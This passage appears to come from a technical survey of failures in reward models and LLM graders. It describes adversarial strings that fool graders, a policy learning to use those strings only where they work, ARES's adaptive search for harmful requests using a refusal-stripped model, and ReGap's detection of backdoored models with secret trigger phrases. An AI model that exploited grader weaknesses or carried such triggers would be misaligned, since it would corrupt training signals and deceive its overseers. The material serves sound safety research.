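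A string's average pass rate can understate the risk with real graders. A grader that always picks its most likely verdict will give the same string the same verdict on a given question every time, so a string with an average pass rate of 10 percent may work reliably on a tenth of the questions. A policy could learn to use the string only on those questions. The developer should therefore break the pass rate down by type of question and compare it with the policy's own success rate on each type.

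A grader that resists every string on one list can still be fooled by strings from a new search. After Li and colleagues repaired Qwen3 30B, strings they had held back from its training fooled it on 0.4 percent of questions. They then repeated the search on two other models with a new random seed, and the strings that had not appeared in the first search fooled the repaired grader on 10.3 percent of questions.

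## Harmful replies that both the policy and the reward model let through

Testing a reward model alone can't show which of its errors a particular policy already benefits from. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from Stony Brook University and Amazon, tests the two models together. The system writes requests for harmful content and checks whether the policy complies and whether the reward model penalizes the harm. It then repairs both models.

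### Four outcomes

| | Reward model penalizes the harmful reply | Reward model gives it a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy replies safely | No failure | Hidden error (Type A) |
| Policy replies harmfully | Policy failure (Type B) | Double failure (Type C) |

A hidden error does no damage yet, but the reward model would not penalize a later policy for writing the harmful reply. With a policy failure, further training can help because the reward model already gives the harmful reply a low score. A double failure is the worst case because the policy already writes the harmful reply and the reward model does not penalize it.

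A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a policy chooses between a safe reply and a harmful one, and writes the harmful one with probability p. Leaving aside the KL penalty, training pushes the log odds of the harmful reply by an amount proportional to

p(1 − p) · (r_harmful − r_safe).

With p = 0.5, a reward model that scores the harmful reply 3 points lower gives a push of −0.75, away from harm. If it scores the two replies equally, the push is zero. If it scores the harmful reply 1 point higher, the push is +0.25, so training makes the harmful reply more likely. The KL penalty helps little, because it only keeps the policy near a reference model that may also tend to give harmful replies.

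Training can also be slow even when the reward model ranks replies correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that this happens when the reward model barely separates the replies that the policy is likely to write. They measure the separation by the variance of the reward over the policy's replies, which is p(1 − p) times the squared gap in this example. The minimum time to gain a given amount of reward grows with the inverse cube root of the average variance. If the gap on every prompt shrank from 3 points to 0.1, the variance would fall 900-fold and the minimum time would rise almost tenfold, although the reward model would still rank every pair correctly. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for training one policy may train another very slowly.

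Even a failure of the policy alone can persist through training, just as policies learned little from mathematics problems they could rarely solve. ARES trains its policy on groups of four replies per prompt. If the policy complies with a harmful request 95 percent of the time, about 81 percent of the groups for that request contain no safe reply to reinforce.

### How ARES searches for failures

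A language model called the Safety Mentor builds each request from four parts: a harmful topic, an identity for the person asking, a task, and a way of presenting the request. Each part has 6 to 12 categories, which allows 5,760 combinations before counting the specific entries within each category. The Mentor also writes a harmful reply and a safe reply to every request. A separate safety classifier removes requests that aren't harmful.

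The policy then answers the request, and a language-model judge rates the answer from 0 (safe) to 5. Any answer rated above 0 counts as harmful. ARES compares the reward model's scores for the Mentor's harmful and safe replies to find hidden errors. It uses the reward model's score for the policy's own harmful reply to separate policy failures from double failures.

Liang and colleagues don't specify what score counts as "high". If ARES uses a fixed cut-off instead of comparing the harmful reply with the safe one, some requests may count as reward-model failures only because of the per-prompt constant in their scores.

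The search starts with 500 rounds in which every entry is equally likely. After that, each success raises the weight w of the entries that produced it:

w′ = min( w · [1 + 0.2 · (judge's rating / 5) + 0.2 · min(reward score / 40, 1)], 0.15 ).

If an entry with a weight of 0.05 leads to a rating of 3 and a reward score of 10, its weight rises to 0.05 × 1.17 = 0.0585. ARES also raises the weight of the whole category, on the assumption that related entries will work too, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The cap of 0.15 keeps one entry from dominating the search. However, if a category has six or fewer entries, their equal starting weights already exceed 0.15, so the formula as printed would lower the weight of a successful entry. Because the reward term uses the raw score, the search slightly favors requests with a high per-prompt constant.

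The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small chatbot, and the reward model was a 4-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series. The Mentor was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model modified to stop it from refusing. ARES found failures in 63.5 percent of its attempts and was set to stop at 4,000 failures, which implies about 6,300 attempts.

The paper doesn't divide that 63.5 percent among the three kinds of failure, so readers can't tell whether double failures are common or rare. This is a serious gap, because double failures are the main reason for testing the two models together.

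### Reward model first, policy second

The first stage of the repair fine-tunes the reward model on preference pairs that rank a safe reply above a harmful one. The harmful reply comes from the Mentor for a hidden error and from the policy for a double failure. Liang and colleagues also mix in two public datasets, HelpSteer2 to preserve general helpfulness and FalseReject to discourage needless refusals.

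The second stage trains the policy against the repaired reward model, using the requests that had produced policy failures and double failures, along with the same two public datasets. It uses Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so small differences in reward produce small policy updates.

The order matters because a policy learns only from the reward model in use during its training. If developers trained the policy first, the faulty scores would leave double failures in place or reinforce them. Repairing the reward model afterwards would not change the policy until they trained it again. Adv-RM follows the same order, but ARES also collects harmful replies from the policy that needs fixing.

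Liang and colleagues didn't test the reverse order. They did, however, train the policy on 3,000 of the requests with the original, unrepaired reward model. These are the safety rates on two public collections of harmful requests, in percent:

| | StrongReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before either repair | 79 | 75 |
| Policy repaired with the original reward model (3,000 requests) | 94 | 86 |
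| Both repaired (4,000 samples) | 97 | 95 |

If all three rows share a starting point, repairing the policy but not the reward model achieved 15 of the 18 points that the full repair gained on StrongReject and 11 of the 20 it gained on HarmBench. The full repair also used more data, which may explain some of the remaining gain. But repairing both models with only 2,000 samples gave 91 percent on HarmBench, 5 points more than repairing the policy alone with 3,000 requests. Repairing the reward model therefore seems to help, though less than the argument about double failures might suggest.

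One explanation is that the reward model already penalized most of the policy's failures. Another is that a policy that learns to refuse some harmful requests also starts refusing similar ones, including those where the reward model is wrong. In that case, training can remove a double failure by correcting similar failures, even though the reward model doesn't penalize the double failure itself. Counting each kind of failure before and after the policy-only repair would show which explanation is right.

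The first stage also depends on correct labels. ARES can assume that its safe reply is better because the Mentor wrote it to be safe. Developers who learn from users' clicks have no such guarantee. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of carefully checked labels to estimate how often the ordinary labels are wrong for each kind of reply. Suppose users approve 36 percent of replies of a certain kind, but they approve bad replies 30 percent of the time and reject good ones 10 percent of the time. The share of good replies is then only

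(0.36 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 10 percent.

Pan and colleagues correct the training loss in the same way. They prove that the corrected loss on average equals the loss on clean labels, provided the estimated error rates are right.

### Safety, ability and needless refusals

Before testing ARES, the researchers trained the policy for helpfulness using only HelpSteer2. They then compared ARES with the same two-stage repair using PKU-SafeRLHF, a general safety dataset with 10,800 preference pairs. All figures in the table are percentages.

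| | Original policy | After helpfulness training | Repaired with general safety data | Repaired with ARES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe replies* | | | | |
| StrongReject | 76 | 79 | 94 | 97 |
| HarmBench | 66 | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 69 | 74 | 82 | 96 |
| RedTeam | 27 | 28 | 67 | 96 |
| *Needless refusals* | | | | |
| XSTest | 11 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| *Ability* | | | | |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57 | 48 | 61 | 56 |
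| GSM8K (school math) | 82 | 80 | 77 | 82 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 69 | 75 | 71 | 73 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 49.2 | 52.0 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

The most striking result is on PKU-SafeRLHF, where ARES beat the policy trained on that dataset's own preference pairs by 14 points. The RedTeam row deserves less weight because the paper's list of benchmarks doesn't describe it and its requests may resemble those ARES generates. Using a Mentor from another model family gave nearly the same results throughout.

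Ability changed little compared with the original policy. Helpfulness training had lowered the MMLU score by 9 points, and the later training recovered 8 of them.

Needless refusals rose from 7 to 10 percent. On XSTest's 250 answerable prompts, this is a difference of seven or eight prompts, which could be due to chance. But the low rate depends on the extra data from FalseReject. Without it, the policy refused 19 percent of these prompts while its safety rate on StrongReject rose to 99 percent, so a developer who looked only at the safety rate would have preferred that version.

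The safety rate is close to a refusal rate. The judge's instructions reserve a rating of 0 for complete refusals and give a 1 to replies that engage only vaguely with the request. A harmless answer that explains the risks could therefore count as unsafe. Confusing refusals with harmless answers in this way can also spoil a neutral baseline. Three security researchers agreed with almost all of the 100 ratings they checked, but they used the same rubric, so their agreement doesn't show that the rubric correctly separates safe replies from unsafe ones.

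Adapting the search made a large difference. When the Mentor chose its entries at random throughout, the repaired policy reached 91 percent on StrongReject and 88 percent on HarmBench, no better than with the general safety data. Liang and colleagues also compared ARES with three earlier systems that generate harmful requests, repairing only the policy each time. ARES gave the highest safety rates and the fewest needless refusals (9 percent, against 13 to 19). Part of ARES's lead may come from its Mentor, since the other systems used the ordinary Qwen model, whose refusals had not been removed.

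The reward model improved most on the Do-Not-Answer part of RewardBench, from 78.7 to 94.8 percent. Its accuracy on XSTest prompts that deserve an answer fell only from 95.2 to 93.4 percent, so it didn't simply learn to favor refusals. Accuracy on chat and reasoning fell by less than half a point. The paper reports that average safety accuracy rose from 93.2 to 97.6 percent, but the first average is weighted by the sizes of the five subsets and the second is unweighted. Weighted by size, the repaired model's average would be about 96.8 percent.

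In a second search on the repaired models, only 4.3 percent of attempts found a failure. If that rate covers all three kinds, the reward model failed on at most 4.3 percent of the new requests. But the search used the same list of parts, so it provides little evidence about kinds of request outside that list. Liang and colleagues note that the list covers only single text requests, not long conversations, tool use, or attacks with strings of odd tokens. They describe most of the remaining failures as ambiguous cases, where stricter training would mainly produce more refusals.

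### ReGap: estimating the reward gap from the policy

ARES needs access to the reward model, which companies often keep private even when they publish the policy. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, propose a measure called ReGap that needs only the aligned policy, its reference model and two replies to the same prompt. It relies on the exact solution for the ideal policy, which can be rearranged to give

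r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The logarithm of π/π_ref is the implicit reward. It shows how much more or less likely training has made a reply. ReGap is the implicit reward of a harmless reply y⁺ minus that of a harmful reply y⁻:

ReGap = log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ).

The Z(x) term cancels, so ReGap has no per-prompt constant. Some definitions of the implicit reward, such as the one in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), include the factor β. ReGap leaves it out, so a gap of 10 corresponds to a reward difference of 1 when β = 0.1.

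Here are invented log-probabilities for two prompts:

| | Reference model | Aligned policy | Implicit reward | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, harmless reply | −30 | −24 | 6 | |
| Prompt 1, harmful reply | −28 | −33 | −5 | 6 − (−5) = 11 |
| Prompt 2, harmless reply | −22 | −20 | 2 | |
| Prompt 2, harmful reply | −35 | −30 | 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |

On prompt 1, training favored the harmless reply, as it should. On prompt 2, the gap is negative, so training raised the odds of the harmful reply against the harmless one by a factor of e^3, or about 20. The aligned policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the harmless reply. A negative gap therefore shows that training moved the policy in the wrong direction on these two replies, but not that the policy will give harmful replies.

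Xie and colleagues tested the measure on five models that other researchers had deliberately corrupted through false feedback, so that a secret phrase made each one comply with harmful requests. ReGap was negative on about 20 percent of prompts without a secret phrase, about 40 percent with a phrase meant for another of the models, and nearly 99 percent with the model's own phrase. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the harmful replies came from the corrupted model with the phrase present and so were bound to be likely under the same conditions in the test.

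When the reward model is unavailable, ReGap could help sort the failures that ARES finds. If a policy complies with a harmful request, a positive gap suggests that training pushed against the harmful reply but not far enough, as in a policy failure. One would expect a negative gap from a double failure. The gap isn't proof, because it reflects all the training that separates the two models, including any stage without a reward model. Training on other prompts can also shift a reply's probability by accident. A developer who has the reward model can determine which failure occurred by scoring the two replies directly.
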